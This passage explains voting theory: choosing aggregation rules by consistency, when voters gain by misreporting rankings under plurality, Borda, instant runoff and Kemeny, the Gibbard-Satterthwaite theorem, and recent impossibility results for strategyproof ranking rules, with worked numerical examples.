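A group could use its own ballots to choose a rule, without settling this dispute in general. Berker and colleagues propose a method for this called Aggregation by Consistency. It takes a list of acceptable rules, applies to each the random-split test that they ran on American city elections, and picks the rule whose rankings for the two halves are closest on average. Peer review is part of the motivation. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two panels, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers.

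In one example, a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them A, C, B, and a third rank them B, C, A. A has two thirds of the first places, B has one third and C has none, so plurality usually gives similar rankings in both halves of the electorate. Each option has exactly a third of the last places, so anti-plurality ties all three over the whole electorate, and an option with more than a third of the last places in one half has less than a third in the other. The method chooses plurality because only the first places distinguish the options here.

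The method has some attractive properties. If every voter reverses her ballot, it switches from a positional rule to its mirror image, such as from plurality to anti-plurality. If every rule on the list elects Condorcet winners, so does the method. In experiments on ballots generated from a known true ranking, it picked the rule that gives the most likely estimate of that ranking. But an option that rises on some ballots may fall in the group ranking because the change makes the method switch rules, even if no rule on the list would have lowered the option by itself. Berker and colleagues prove that every anonymous method of picking rules has this problem if it switches to the mirror-image rule when all ballots are reversed.

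Consistency also doesn't settle the disagreement between Borda's supporters and Condorcet's. Suppose three quarters of a large electorate rank the options A, B, C, D, E and the other quarter rank them B, C, D, E, A. Pairwise majority puts A first in nearly every random half of the voters. The Borda rule gives B a small lead overall, so if the electorate is large enough, it puts B first in nearly every half. Both rules are stable, and the group still has to decide whether the quarter who put A last should be able to outweigh the majority who put A first.

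## When can a voter change the winner by misreporting a ranking?

A voter can benefit under the Borda rule by falsely widening the gap between two options, and under other rules by misreporting in other ways. A voter manipulates a choice rule if she reports a ranking other than her own and thereby gets a winner she prefers to the one her true ranking would have produced, with everyone else's ballots unchanged. A rule is manipulable if some voter can do this on at least one profile, and strategyproof if no voter ever can. "Manipulation" is a technical term here and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

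### Compromise and burying

The 23-voter profile used earlier shows the two basic forms of misreporting. Four voters rank the options A, B, C, five rank them A, C, B, eight rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A.

Plurality elects A, with 9 first places to B's 8 and C's 6. This is the worst result for the six voters who rank the options C, B, A. If two of them put B first, B wins with 10. In this tactic, called compromise, a voter raises an option above her favourite because it has a better chance than her favourite of beating something she likes even less.

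The Borda rule elects B, with 26 points to C's 25 and A's 18. If two of the voters who prefer C, then B, then A instead report C, A, B, the scores become C 25, B 24 and A 20, and C wins. This tactic, in which a voter ranks a strong rival of her favourite below options she likes less, is called burying.

In both cases the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The buriers never change their order of B and C, yet the group's order of B and C reverses. The compromisers keep B above A throughout, yet the group's order of A and B reverses. In each case the first voter to misreport produces a tie, and the second breaks it. A single voter can therefore change the winner under any tie-breaking rule. The first voter's lie is enough if the tie-break favors her, and otherwise the second voter's lie changes the winner.

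Rules differ in which forms of misreporting can change the winner. Burying cannot help under plurality, which counts only first places. Under instant runoff, the places below a voter's favourite count only once the favourite is eliminated, so rearranging them cannot help the favourite win. Compromise can still work under instant runoff. In the Alaskan election of August 2022, if 2,589 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, Palin would have had 56,421 first places to Begich's 56,423. She would have been eliminated before him, and he would have beaten Peltola.

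Rules that elect Condorcet winners are open to burying because false ballots can create a majority cycle. B is the Condorcet winner under the 23 voters' true rankings. If four voters whose true ranking is C, B, A report C, A, B instead, then A appears to beat B by 13 to 10, while B still beats C by 12 to 11 and C still beats A by 14 to 9. The Kemeny rule overrides the narrowest of these majorities, B's over C, and elects C.

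Under the Borda rule, a voter can combine two forms of misreporting on one ballot, raising one option and lowering another. Suppose one voter ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D, and two others rank them C, B, D, A. C wins with 7 points to B's 6. If the first voter instead reports B, A, D, C, she raises B and lowers C, and B wins 7 to 6. Either change alone would have produced a tie.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

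In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting method is free of manipulation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for methods that do not use chance, and Satterthwaite proved it independently. The theorem concerns choice rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible profile.
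- It names exactly one winner.
- At least three different options can win, each on some profile.

Any such rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. Under a dictatorial rule, one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win. The theorem does not assume IIA, unanimity or equal treatment of voters.

The third condition is about how many options can win, not how many are on the ballot. A rule that always holds a majority vote between A and B is strategyproof even if voters rank ten options, because the other eight never win. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018) point out in *The Geometry of Manipulation* that the theorem cannot be strengthened here, because dictatorships are strategyproof, and so are rules with two possible winners under which extra support never hurts an option.

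Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general result that also covers ballots other than rankings. If a method without chance has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some voter can have preferences for which no single ballot is best regardless of how the others vote. This applies to grading too, although grading can avoid Arrow's conflict. In the earlier example of median grading, B won although the second voter preferred A. If she had graded A "excellent" instead of "acceptable", A's median would have risen above B's and A would have won. With only two options, she can safely give her favourite the top grade and the other the bottom grade, but with a third she must also grade her second choice, and the best grade for it depends on how the others vote.

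### A proof from Arrow's theorem

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves the theorem by building a group ranking from a strategyproof choice rule. For simplicity, we assume every option can win.

The proof starts from a property of strategyproof rules called the reversal condition here. If one voter changes her ballot and the winner changes from X to Y, her first ballot must rank X above Y and her second must rank Y above X. If the first ballot ranked Y above X, a voter whose true ranking was the first ballot would gain by submitting the second. If the second ballot ranked X above Y, a voter whose true ranking was the second ballot would gain by submitting the first.

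It follows that if every voter ranks some set of options above all the others, the winner comes from that set. To show this, we can start from a profile where an option in the set wins and replace the ballots one at a time with ballots that rank the set on top. The winner could leave the set only if some voter's new ballot ranked an option outside the set above one inside it, and none does.

Now construct the group ranking. To compare A with B, move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's own order of the two, and see which one the rule elects. One of them must win. The resulting comparisons meet Arrow's conditions:

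- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers A to B, then A is first on all the altered ballots, so A wins.
- **IIA.** Take two profiles in which every voter orders A and B the same way, and move both options to the top in each. Changing the first set of ballots into the second, one at a time, never reverses anyone's order of A and B, so the winner cannot change.
- **Transitivity.** Suppose the comparisons put A above B, B above C and C above A. Move all three to the top of every ballot. One of them wins, and since the cycle is symmetrical, call the winner A. Now drop B to third place on each ballot in turn. No option rises above A on any ballot, so by the reversal condition A keeps winning. But A and C are now the top two everywhere, so the group ranking must put A above C, which contradicts the cycle.

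By Arrow's theorem, this group ranking has a dictator. We still need to show that she also controls the original choice rule. If the rule elects X on some profile, we can move X and any other option Y to the top of every ballot, one ballot at a time. No option passes X on any ballot, so X still wins, and the group ranking puts X above Y. Since this holds for every Y, the winner is always at the top of the group ranking and is therefore the dictator's favourite.

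This construction gives pairwise majority when applied to plurality, the Borda rule or instant runoff, because the more popular of two options wins when every ballot ranks those two above the rest. The transitivity step then shows where to look for a manipulation. Suppose plurality's tie-break chooses A on the three ballots of the majority cycle. If the second voter, whose true ranking is B, C, A, puts C first, C wins with two first places, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

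### The value of a lie in honest votes

The theorem separates rules that never reward a lie from rules that sometimes do, and nearly every rule in use falls in the second group. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure how much a lie can achieve. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would guarantee her a result at least as good as her best false one. With *n* voters and *m* options, the worst cases are as follows:

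| Rule | Honest copies needed | With 1,001 voters and 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | *m* − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Instant runoff | *n* − 1 | 1,000 |

The Borda figure does not grow with the electorate because one ballot can change the scores by only a limited amount. Suppose a voter prefers Y to X. Her honest ballot gives Y a lead of at least one point over X, and no ballot can give Y a lead of more than *m* − 1, so a lie improves Y's position by at most *m* − 2 points. Each additional copy of her honest ballot improves it by at least one point. With three options, a lie therefore helps Y against X no more than one extra honest ballot would. In the 23-voter example, the two false ballots elected C, and two more honest C, B, A ballots would also elect C, by 29 points to 28.

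Berker and colleagues also prove that if every option can win under an anonymous rule, the rule cannot guarantee a figure below *m* − 2 for electorates of every size. With three options this bound is one, which already follows from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, but with more options the new result is stronger. Every anonymous rule that always elects Condorcet winners has a worst case of at least (*n* − 1)/2.

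These results conflict with the Borda rule's reputation for being easy to manipulate. When critics raised this problem, Borda replied, in the usual paraphrase, that he intended his scheme "only for honest men". But the measure covers only the greatest advantage a single voter can ever have, and a rule can limit that advantage while still giving many voters a small one.

### Leaving the choice partly to chance

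The theorem does not cover rules that use a lottery. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes two that are strategyproof. One draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A lie under the second rule can only matter if it hands victory to the option the voter likes less. A third possibility is to draw two options and one ballot, and to elect whichever option that ballot ranks higher. Each option's chance of winning is then proportional to its Borda score. For the 23 voters, the chances are:

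| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ballot | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Two options, then a majority vote | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Two options and one ballot | 26% | 38% | 36% |

A voter's ranking alone does not determine which lottery over the options she prefers. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C might prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C, or the reverse. Gibbard therefore calls a random rule strategyproof only if no voter can raise her expected value by misreporting her ranking, whichever values consistent with her true ranking she gives the options.

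He proved that every such rule is a lottery over rules in which a single voter's ballot decides the result and rules in which only two options can win. If there are at least three options, and the rule must also never elect one that everyone likes less than some other, it must draw a voter at random and elect her favourite. Drawing two options fails this test because the draw may leave out an option that everyone ranks first.

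Even a rule that elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter can miss a good compromise. Suppose one person ranks the options A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Each values C nine tenths as much as their favourite and places no value on their last choice. The random draw gives each of them half the value of their favourite on average, while electing C would give each nine tenths. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule that never misses an improvement of this kind must have a dictator.

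He concluded that strategyproof lotteries are "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, but Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, think some of them may be reasonable. The table shows the objection to drawing a ballot, since the most likely winner is A, whom 14 of the 23 voters rank last.

### Allowing several winners

A rule can also return a set of tied winners and leave the final choice open, which makes it less clear when a voter gains by misreporting. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, compare the set produced by a voter's true ballot with the new set produced by a false one. They count the false ballot as manipulation in two cases. In the first, the new set contains an option she likes better than everything in the old set, so an extreme optimist would gain. In the second, the old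 set contains an option she likes less than everything in the new set, so an extreme pessimist would gain.

They prove that with three or more options, a rule is manipulable in this sense if it meets three conditions. First, every option is among the winners for some set of rankings. Second, no voter's favourite is always the sole winner. Third, the rule names a single winner when all voters submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and the remaining voter's ranking differs only by swapping the top two options. Without the third condition, a rule could avoid being manipulable by always declaring every option tied, or by always naming the favourites of the same two voters as the winners.

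Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares all the options tied. On the three ballots of the majority cycle, A, B and C tie. If the first voter reports B, A, C instead of A, B, C, then B becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone. The lie rules out her last choice, C, but also her first choice, A, so it is sensible if she fears C but not if she expects the tie-break to favour A. Duggan and Schwartz acknowledge that, with three voters and three options, this rule cannot be manipulated if a lie counts as manipulation only when it benefits the voter however the tie is broken.

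Conitzer and Walsh identify the main drawback of rules that return a set of winners, which is that most groups eventually need one winner. Adding a fixed tie-break turns such a rule into an ordinary choice rule, to which Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies. If the tie-break is random, Gibbard's theorem about lotteries applies instead. Returning a set prevents manipulation only while voters do not know how the group will choose from it, and only if they respond to that uncertainty in the right way.

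### Single-peaked preferences and the median

A rule can pick a single winner without using chance and still be strategyproof if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. Suppose five committee members want to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 thousand pounds, and the rule picks the median, 30. The member who wants 60 cannot raise it, because any report of 30 or more leaves the median at 30 and any lower report reduces it. If the rule picked the average instead, the result would be 40, and the member who wants 80 could raise it to 50 by asking for 130.

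The median is the Condorcet winner here, and electing the Condorcet winner gives no voter a reason to lie unless a lie could create a cycle. If a voter prefers Y to the Condorcet winner X, her honest ballot already counts for Y against X, so no lie can make Y beat X and become the Condorcet winner. Single-peaked ballots from an odd number of voters never produce a cycle.

Moulin showed in 1980 which other rules are strategyproof in this setting. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, restates the result for anonymous rules that never choose an option everyone likes less than another. Each such rule adds *n* − 1 fixed ballots to the *n* real ones and takes the median. With five members, putting two of the four fixed ballots at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, while putting all four at the bottom gives the lowest figure any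 member wants. A group can therefore build a bias towards low spending into its rule without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

The method requires voters' preferences to fit the line, and a rule cannot make them fit. Conitzer and Walsh observe that rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked merely forces some voters to misreport. The method can also fail when a decision has two dimensions, such as spending on schools and on roads. Taking the median of each works if a voter's ideal roads budget does not depend on what the group spends on schools. If the ideal roads budget may depend even slightly on school spending, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous favourites can be a dictatorship.

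### Does strategic voting do harm?

Satterthwaite listed several objections to manipulation in his doctoral thesis. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) answers them and argues that democrats should not worry about manipulation.

One objection to strategic voting is that it is unfair, because voters who understand the rule and know how others will vote have more influence. Surveys of recent British elections suggest that older people vote more strategically than younger ones, and richer people more than poorer ones, though education makes little difference. These gaps are smaller than the gaps in turnout, but they add to them. Dowding and van Hees reply that the problem is unequal information, and that the chance to vote strategically encourages people to learn how the rule works and what others want. That is a reasonable hope if the public has time to learn, but until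 then some people will still cast less effective votes.

They respond similarly to the objection that strategic voting wastes effort, arguing that finding out what others want and forming coalitions is a large part of politics. Conitzer and Walsh argue instead that each voter gains from working out her best ballot, even though all voters would be better off if nobody did.

Manipulation also hides information. If supporters of a third party vote for someone else, nobody learns how popular the party was, which makes it harder to find good candidates for the next election. An option that most people like may lose because everyone expects it to. Dowding and van Hees point out that people can also mislead one another in a two-candidate race, where no voter can gain by casting a false ballot. For instance, one side may pretend that its opponent is certain to win so that the opponent's supporters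 stay at home. A strategyproof rule would therefore not end deception, but the ballots would still be a more accurate record of opinion.

Dowding and van Hees concede most to the objection that strategic voting makes results unpredictable. Suppose, under the Borda rule, that all six C, B, A voters bury B by reporting C, A, B, and all eight B, C, A voters bury C by reporting B, A, C. A then wins with 32 points to B's 20 and C's 17, although all fourteen of these voters truly rank A last. They would all regret the result, but none could reverse it by changing only her own ballot.

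Some critics object to misreporting because it is dishonest. Dowding and van Hees reply that a supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in 2000 was sincerely trying to elect Gore, the best candidate she thought could win. They call manipulation sincere if voters can achieve it just by moving the option they want to elect to the top of their ballots. They prove that a rule allows only sincere manipulation exactly when a winning option always still wins after some voters move it to the top, however they rearrange the other options. Plurality meets this condition, but the Borda rule does not, since C wins when two voters report C, A, B but loses when they report C, B, A. The difference between compromise and burying is real, but plurality meets the condition partly because it ignores everything below first place, where a voter might otherwise lie.

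Strategic voting can also make the result reflect how strongly voters feel. Under plurality, a voter who ranks C first, B second and A last has more reason to abandon C for B if she detests A than if she barely prefers B to A, so the people who compromise are likely to be those who care most about stopping A. Dowding and van Hees cite simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which strategic voting under some well-known rules gave voters more of what they wanted, on average over a series of votes, than sincere voting did. Burying reveals less about strength of feeling, because a voter who is almost indifferent between B and C loses nothing by putting B last if A seems to have no chance.

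In the 23-voter example, the two forms also differ in whether they help elect the Condorcet winner, B. Compromise under plurality makes B win instead of A, whom most voters rank last. Burying under the Borda rule makes C win instead of B, although a majority prefers B to C. A group that wants to elect Condorcet winners therefore has good reason to worry about burying under the Borda rule, and little to discourage compromise under plurality.

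## Does the incentive to misreport disappear when the outcome is a whole ranking?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem covers rules that name a single winner. When the outcome is a whole ranking, a lie that moves one option the way the voter wants may move others the wrong way, so a well-designed rule might make lying pointless. Some rules achieve this with three options. But a theorem from 2026 shows that, for many sizes of electorate, no rule can achieve it with four or more options while also treating voters equally and respecting unanimous preferences.

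### When does a voter prefer one group ranking to another?

To tell whether a voter gains from a lie, we need to know which of two group rankings she prefers, and her ballot doesn't determine this. Suppose her true ranking is ABC (A first, B second, C third). She presumably likes ABC best as the group ranking, but she might prefer either BAC, which puts her favourite second, or CAB, which puts her last choice first.

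She is usually assumed to prefer the ranking at the smaller Kemeny distance from her own, meaning the one that reverses fewer of her pairs. BAC reverses one and CAB reverses two, so she prefers BAC. By this measure, a ranking rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever bring the group ranking closer to her true ranking by reporting a false one.

Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, justify this choice with a 2018 theorem by Can and Storcken. The theorem shows that the Kemeny distance is the only measure that meets four requirements. It satisfies the ordinary mathematical conditions for a distance, treats all options alike, and sets the smallest distance between two different rankings at 1. When one ranking lies between two others, its distances to them also sum to the distance between them.

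They also describe a case where the measure gives a doubtful answer. A professor ranks three job candidates ABC, and his department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who turns out to be available. BAC and ACB are both at distance 1 from his ranking, so by this measure he should be indifferent between them. But ACB gives him a better result if all three are available, or only A and B, while BAC is better only if B and C are available and A is not. Unless that last case is especially likely, he has good reason to prefer ACB. The Kemeny distance gives a swap at the top of a ranking the same weight as one at the bottom, so it is less suited to a committee that will make a single offer than to one that will use the whole list.

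### Two lies that work under the Kemeny rule

Voters can manipulate the Kemeny rule even though it minimizes the total of the distances they care about, as the two examples below show. The first comes from Lederer (2026), *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, and the second from Athanasoglou (2016), *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*.

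| Voter | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | DCBA |
| 2 | CDAB | DACB |
| 3 | DBAC | BDAC |
| 4 | BCDA | CBDA |
| 5 | ADCB | ABCD |

In the first example, every pairwise contest ends 3 to 2. D beats A and B, A beats B and C, B beats C, and C beats D. The Kemeny rule overrides the last of these majorities and returns DABC, with a total distance of 13. The fourth voter's true ranking, BCDA, is at distance 4 from this result. If she reports CBDA instead, C beats B, so B loses all its contests. The other three options form a cycle, and three rankings tie with a total distance of 13: CDAB, ACDB and DACB. Her distance falls to 3 if the tie-break picks CDAB, but rises to 5 if it picks either of the others.

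The second example works under any tie-break. The first voter's true ranking is DCBA. If she reports it honestly, the Kemeny rule returns BDAC, which is at distance 3 from it. If she reports CDBA instead, the result is CBDA, at distance 2. Her false report reverses D's 3 to 2 majority over C. The rule then overrides the majority for A over C, which she opposes, instead of the majority for C over B, which she supports. She loses D's place above C in the result, but C now ranks above both A and B, as she wants.

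### Betweenness strategyproofness

In *Strategy-proofness of social welfare functions*, Bossert and Storcken (1992) were the first to use the Kemeny distance to define strategyproofness for ranking rules. They required that no group of voters could all gain by misreporting together. They proved that with more than three options, no rule that can return every ranking meets both this requirement and a technical condition on how the result responds to certain changes in the ballots.

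Preventing groups from gaining by misreporting together is a severe requirement, and the Kemeny rule fails it even with three options. In an example from Athanasoglou, five voters report ABC, CBA, CAB, ABC and BCA. The majorities form a cycle, and the tie-break selects BCA, which is at distance 2 from both the third and the fourth voter's true rankings. If these two voters both report ACB instead, the result is ACB, which is at distance 1 from each of their true rankings.

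Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, took the opposite approach and counted a lie as successful only when the gain is indisputable. Their condition, betweenness strategyproofness, requires that a voter's lie never change the group ranking to one that falls between the honest result and her true ranking. Such a ranking agrees with her on every pair where the honest result did and on at least one more, so she should prefer it however she weighs the pairs.

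The Kemeny rule meets this condition for any number of options. Suppose X is the result when a voter reports honestly, and Y reverses some of X's pairs to match her preferences without reversing any that already match. Her honest ballot agrees with Y on every pair where X and Y differ, so no other ballot could help Y more against X. Since X wins anyway, Y cannot overtake it if she reports something else.

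The Borda rule fails even this weak test. In the earlier 23-voter example, it gives the group ranking BCA, but two voters whose true ranking is CBA can change it to exactly CBA by reporting CAB. One of those two ballots must change the result by itself, and the tie-break determines which one.

Betweenness strategyproofness does not rule out a lie that reverses even one pair the voter agreed with, however many others it corrects. Athanasoglou gives an example with seven voters and six options in which a voter's true ranking is BFDECA. The Kemeny rule returns CFBDAE, which puts her second-to-last choice first and disagrees with her on six pairs. If she reports AFBEDC, with her last choice at the top, the result is FBDAEC, which disagrees with her on only three. The lie moves C from first place to last, which corrects four pairs but places C below A, the one option she likes less. Because of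 that one pair, the new result does not lie between the old one and her own ranking, though most people in her position would probably still prefer it.

### Why three options are easier

With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof in the full sense if it breaks ties suitably. Suppose a voter's true ranking is ABC. Under betweenness strategyproofness, the voter cannot lie to move the result to a ranking between the honest result and ABC, or to ABC itself. This rules out every gain when the honest result is at distance 1 from ABC, because only ABC would be an improvement, and when it is CBA, because every other ranking lies between CBA and ABC. That leaves honest results at distance 2, such as CAB. The two rankings at distance 1 from ABC are ACB, which lies between CAB and ABC, and BAC, which is the exact reverse of CAB. A successful lie would therefore have to reverse the whole group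 ranking.

Athanasoglou proved that the Kemeny rule can make that jump only if all the pairwise contests are tied, either before or after the lie. Such ties are impossible with an odd number of voters. With an even number, Athanasoglou and colleagues found exactly which tie-breaking orders prevent the jump. One such order puts rankings closer to a fixed benchmark first.

An example with two voters shows why the tie-break matters. If they report ABC and CBA, all six rankings tie. Suppose the tie-break picks CAB. If the first voter reports BAC instead of her true ranking, ABC, then BAC, BCA and CBA tie. If the tie-break now picks BAC, she gains by lying, because the distance between the outcome and her true ranking falls from 2 to 1. If the tie-break instead uses CAB as a benchmark and picks the tied ranking closest to it, the outcome is CBA, the reverse of her true ranking.

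### Strategyproof rules for four or more options

Athanasoglou's second example shows that the Kemeny rule is not strategyproof with four options, and the same is true of the other families of rules he examined. A rule that ignores the ballots or copies one voter's ranking is strategyproof, but until recently nobody knew of any other rule that was strategyproof for every number of options and voters.

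Athanasoglou and colleagues found a family of rules, called semi-dictator rules, that remove the incentive to misreport. These rules adopt one voter's ranking, except that the other voters decide the order of certain neighbouring pairs. With five options, for example, the others may decide the order of her top two and of her bottom two. If the pairs are too close together, she can gain by misreporting. Suppose the others instead decide the order of her first and second choices and of her third and fourth. Her true ranking is ABCDE, and the only other voter reports BADCE. If she reports truthfully, the result is BADCE, at distance 2 from her ranking. If she reports ACBDE, the other voter decides the order of A and C and of B and D. The other voter agrees with her reported order of both pairs, so the result is ACBDE, at distance 1 from her true ranking.

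Such rules satisfy unanimity and treat all options alike, but they treat voters very unequally. Athanasoglou and colleagues therefore searched by computer for an anonymous rule for two voters and four options, and found one that also satisfies unanimity and strategyproofness. It does so by putting one option as low as unanimity allows. That option comes last on 300 of the 576 profiles and first on only 36, while each of the other options comes first on 180. They suspected that no such rule exists in general, but could not prove it.

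### The impossibility theorem

Lederer proved that no rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof when there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or when there are four options and the number of voters is a multiple of 4. The theorem does not require equal treatment of the options, so in these cases a rule cannot satisfy all three properties by favouring some options, as the rule for two voters does. The theorem also does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

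| Options | Number of voters | Can a rule meet all three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any | Yes, such as the Kemeny rule with a suitable tie-break |
| 4 | 2, 3 or 5 | Yes |
| 4 | a multiple of 4 | No |
| 4 | other numbers above 5 | The theorem leaves this open |
| 5 or more | even | No |
| 5 or more | odd, from 3 up | The theorem leaves this open |

The impossibility also holds for an odd number of voters, at least three, if there are five or more options and the rule must also put X above Y whenever all voters but one do. The proof fixes one voter's ballot, which leaves a rule for an even number of voters that would satisfy all three of the original conditions. All the common rules meet this stronger form of unanimity once there are enough voters for the number of options. Under the Borda rule, for example, a lone dissenter can give Y at most *m* − 1 points more than X, so more than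 *m* voters are enough.

None of the conditions is redundant. A rule that always returns the same ranking violates only unanimity, a dictatorship violates only anonymity, and the Kemeny rule violates only strategyproofness. Replacing anonymity with a ban on dictators would remove the impossibility, because semi-dictator rules would then satisfy all the conditions.

### How a computer found the proof

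With two voters and five options there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 profiles. A rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each, so there are too many rules to check one by one. Lederer used the method that Brandt, Geist and Peters had applied to the no-show paradox, and wrote the three conditions as one logical formula for a program called a SAT solver. If no rule meets all three conditions, no assignment of "true" and "false" to the formula's variables satisfies it.

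Each variable stands for a statement of the form "on this profile, the rule returns this ranking". Anonymity makes the order of the two ballots irrelevant, which reduces the number of profiles to 7,260. Unanimity removes every variable whose ranking puts X above Y when both voters prefer Y. One set of constraints requires the rule to return exactly one ranking for each profile, and another forbids pairs of results that would reward a voter for lying. In Lederer's four-option example, a strategyproof rule that returns DABC on the honest ballots must not return CDAB when the fourth voter reports CBDA.

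For two voters and five options, the formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 constraints. The solver proved in less than a minute that no assignment satisfies it, and also proved this of the formula for four voters and four options.

Two arguments extend these cases to the whole theorem. Given a suitable rule for seven options, one could build a rule for five by adding two dummy options in a fixed order at the bottom of every ballot, applying the seven-option rule, and deleting the dummies from the result. Unanimity keeps the dummies at the bottom, so they do not affect the distances between rankings. Similarly, one could turn a rule for six voters into a rule for two by counting each ballot three times. If a voter could gain by lying under the new rule, then changing her three copies to the false ballot one at a time would bring the result closer to her true ranking in at least one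 step. The six-voter rule would then not be strategyproof either.

The solver's argument is hard for people to check. The smallest version that Lederer found for two voters and five options involves about 200 profiles, takes more than 20 pages, and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times. The one for four voters and four options involves thousands of profiles. Eberl and Lederer (2026) therefore verified the theorem, in a conference paper with the same title, using Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. They verified both base cases and the two extensions. A reader who trusts Isabelle only has to check that the three conditions are defined correctly.

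### Why following majorities rewards lies

Lederer also proved a related theorem by hand. A rule is majority-consistent if it returns the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever there is one. The Kemeny rule and many others based on pairwise contests are majority-consistent. With at least four options, no such rule is strategyproof for nine or more voters, except possibly for 10, 12, 14 or 16, which the proof does not cover. For exactly four options, a computer proof covers every number of voters from three up.

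The proof uses nine voters, whose true rankings are CDBA, BADC, DBAC, CBAD, ADCB, CADB, DCBA, DABC and ABCD. The majorities agree with the ranking ADCB on every pair except one, because five voters to four prefer B to A. That creates a cycle, so majority-consistency does not say what the result should be. But if one of several voters changes her ballot slightly, the cycle disappears and the rule has no choice:

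| True ranking | False ballot | Result after the lie | Distance from true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDBA | CDAB | ADCB | 4 |
| BADC | ABDC | ADCB | 3 |
| DBAC | DABC | ADCB | 3 |
| CBAD | CABD | ADCB | 4 |
| ADCB | DABC | DBAC | 3 |

If the rule is strategyproof, none of these voters can do better by lying, so the honest result must be no further from each true ranking than the distance in the last column. Any ranking with A, C or D last exceeds at least one of these limits, so B must be last. The result then disagrees on three pairs with the voter who ranks the options BADC, which is her limit. The other three options must therefore be in her order, which makes the result ADCB.

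If the third voter reports DBCA instead of DBAC, the majorities again form a cycle, and five similar comparisons force the result DCBA. Her true ranking, DBAC, is at distance 3 from ADCB but only 2 from DCBA. She therefore gains by lying, so the rule cannot be strategyproof.

### Does the result depend on the Kemeny distance?

Lederer's theorems assume that voters compare rankings by Kemeny distance, and a different assumption can change the answer in either direction. If voters care only about who is ranked first, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, and the incentive to misreport remains. An intermediate assumption is that voters count every pair but give more weight to pairs that involve the top of the group ranking. Lederer leaves open whether any such weighting allows an attractive strategyproof rule.

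A rule might also need to work for voters who compare rankings in different ways. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bonkoungou that, among rules that treat all options alike, only dictatorships are strategyproof for all preferences over rankings that are consistent with betweenness. This requirement is much stricter than Bossert and Sprumont's, under which a lie counts as manipulation only if every voter with such preferences would welcome it.

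Allowing ties in the rankings can help remove the incentive to misreport. In *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation*, Savaglio and Vannucci (2022) identify all the strategyproof rules for the case where rankings may contain ties and voters' preferences over rankings are single-peaked in a sense based on betweenness. These include a rule based on majorities and many others that give every voter a say.

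A group can also draw one ballot at random and adopt it as the group ranking. This rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, but an unpopular view may prevail, as it may when a ballot is drawn to choose a winner. A third possibility is to restrict which rankings voters can submit. Suppose the possible rankings form a single sequence from one ranking to its reverse, with each step swapping one pair. Voters' preferences over those rankings are then single-peaked along the sequence, and Lederer suggests that versions of Moulin's median rules may be strategyproof there.

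### The incentive ratio

A rule that sometimes rewards lies may still keep the rewards small. Finding a successful lie takes effort and information about other people's ballots, so voters may not bother if they can gain little. Lederer measures the possible gain by the incentive ratio. Let a voter's agreement with a group ranking be the number of pairs that it puts in her order. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so her agreement is that number minus the Kemeny distance. The incentive ratio is the largest possible value of

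agreement after the lie ÷ agreement when honest

over all profiles, voters and lies, with any number of voters. A ratio of 1 means that the rule is strategyproof. If a voter can gain when the honest result disagrees with her on every pair, the ratio is infinite. In Athanasoglou's four-option example, agreement rises from 3 pairs to 4, a ratio of 1.33, but the worst cases are much larger:

| Rule | Incentive ratio (at least four options) | With five options |
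|---|---|---|
| Any positional rule | infinite | infinite |
| Kemeny rule | between *m*(*m* − 1)/2 − *m* and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | between 5 and 10 |
| Other distance-based rules | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | 10 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | *m* − 2 | 3 |

The 23-voter example shows how plurality gets an infinite ratio. The honest result is ABC, the exact reverse of what the six CBA voters want. If two of them put B first, the result is BAC, which agrees with their true ranking on one pair. Whichever of the two ballots changes the result raises its voter's agreement from 0 pairs to 1. Gains can be larger under rules such as Borda's, which give fewer points for each lower place. Suppose 120 voters each submit a different one of the 120 possible rankings of five options. All the options tie, so the tie-break determines the whole group ranking, which is the exact reverse of one voter's true ranking. If she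 moves her favourite down to third place, her second and third choices rise to the top of the group ranking, and her agreement rises from 0 pairs to 4.

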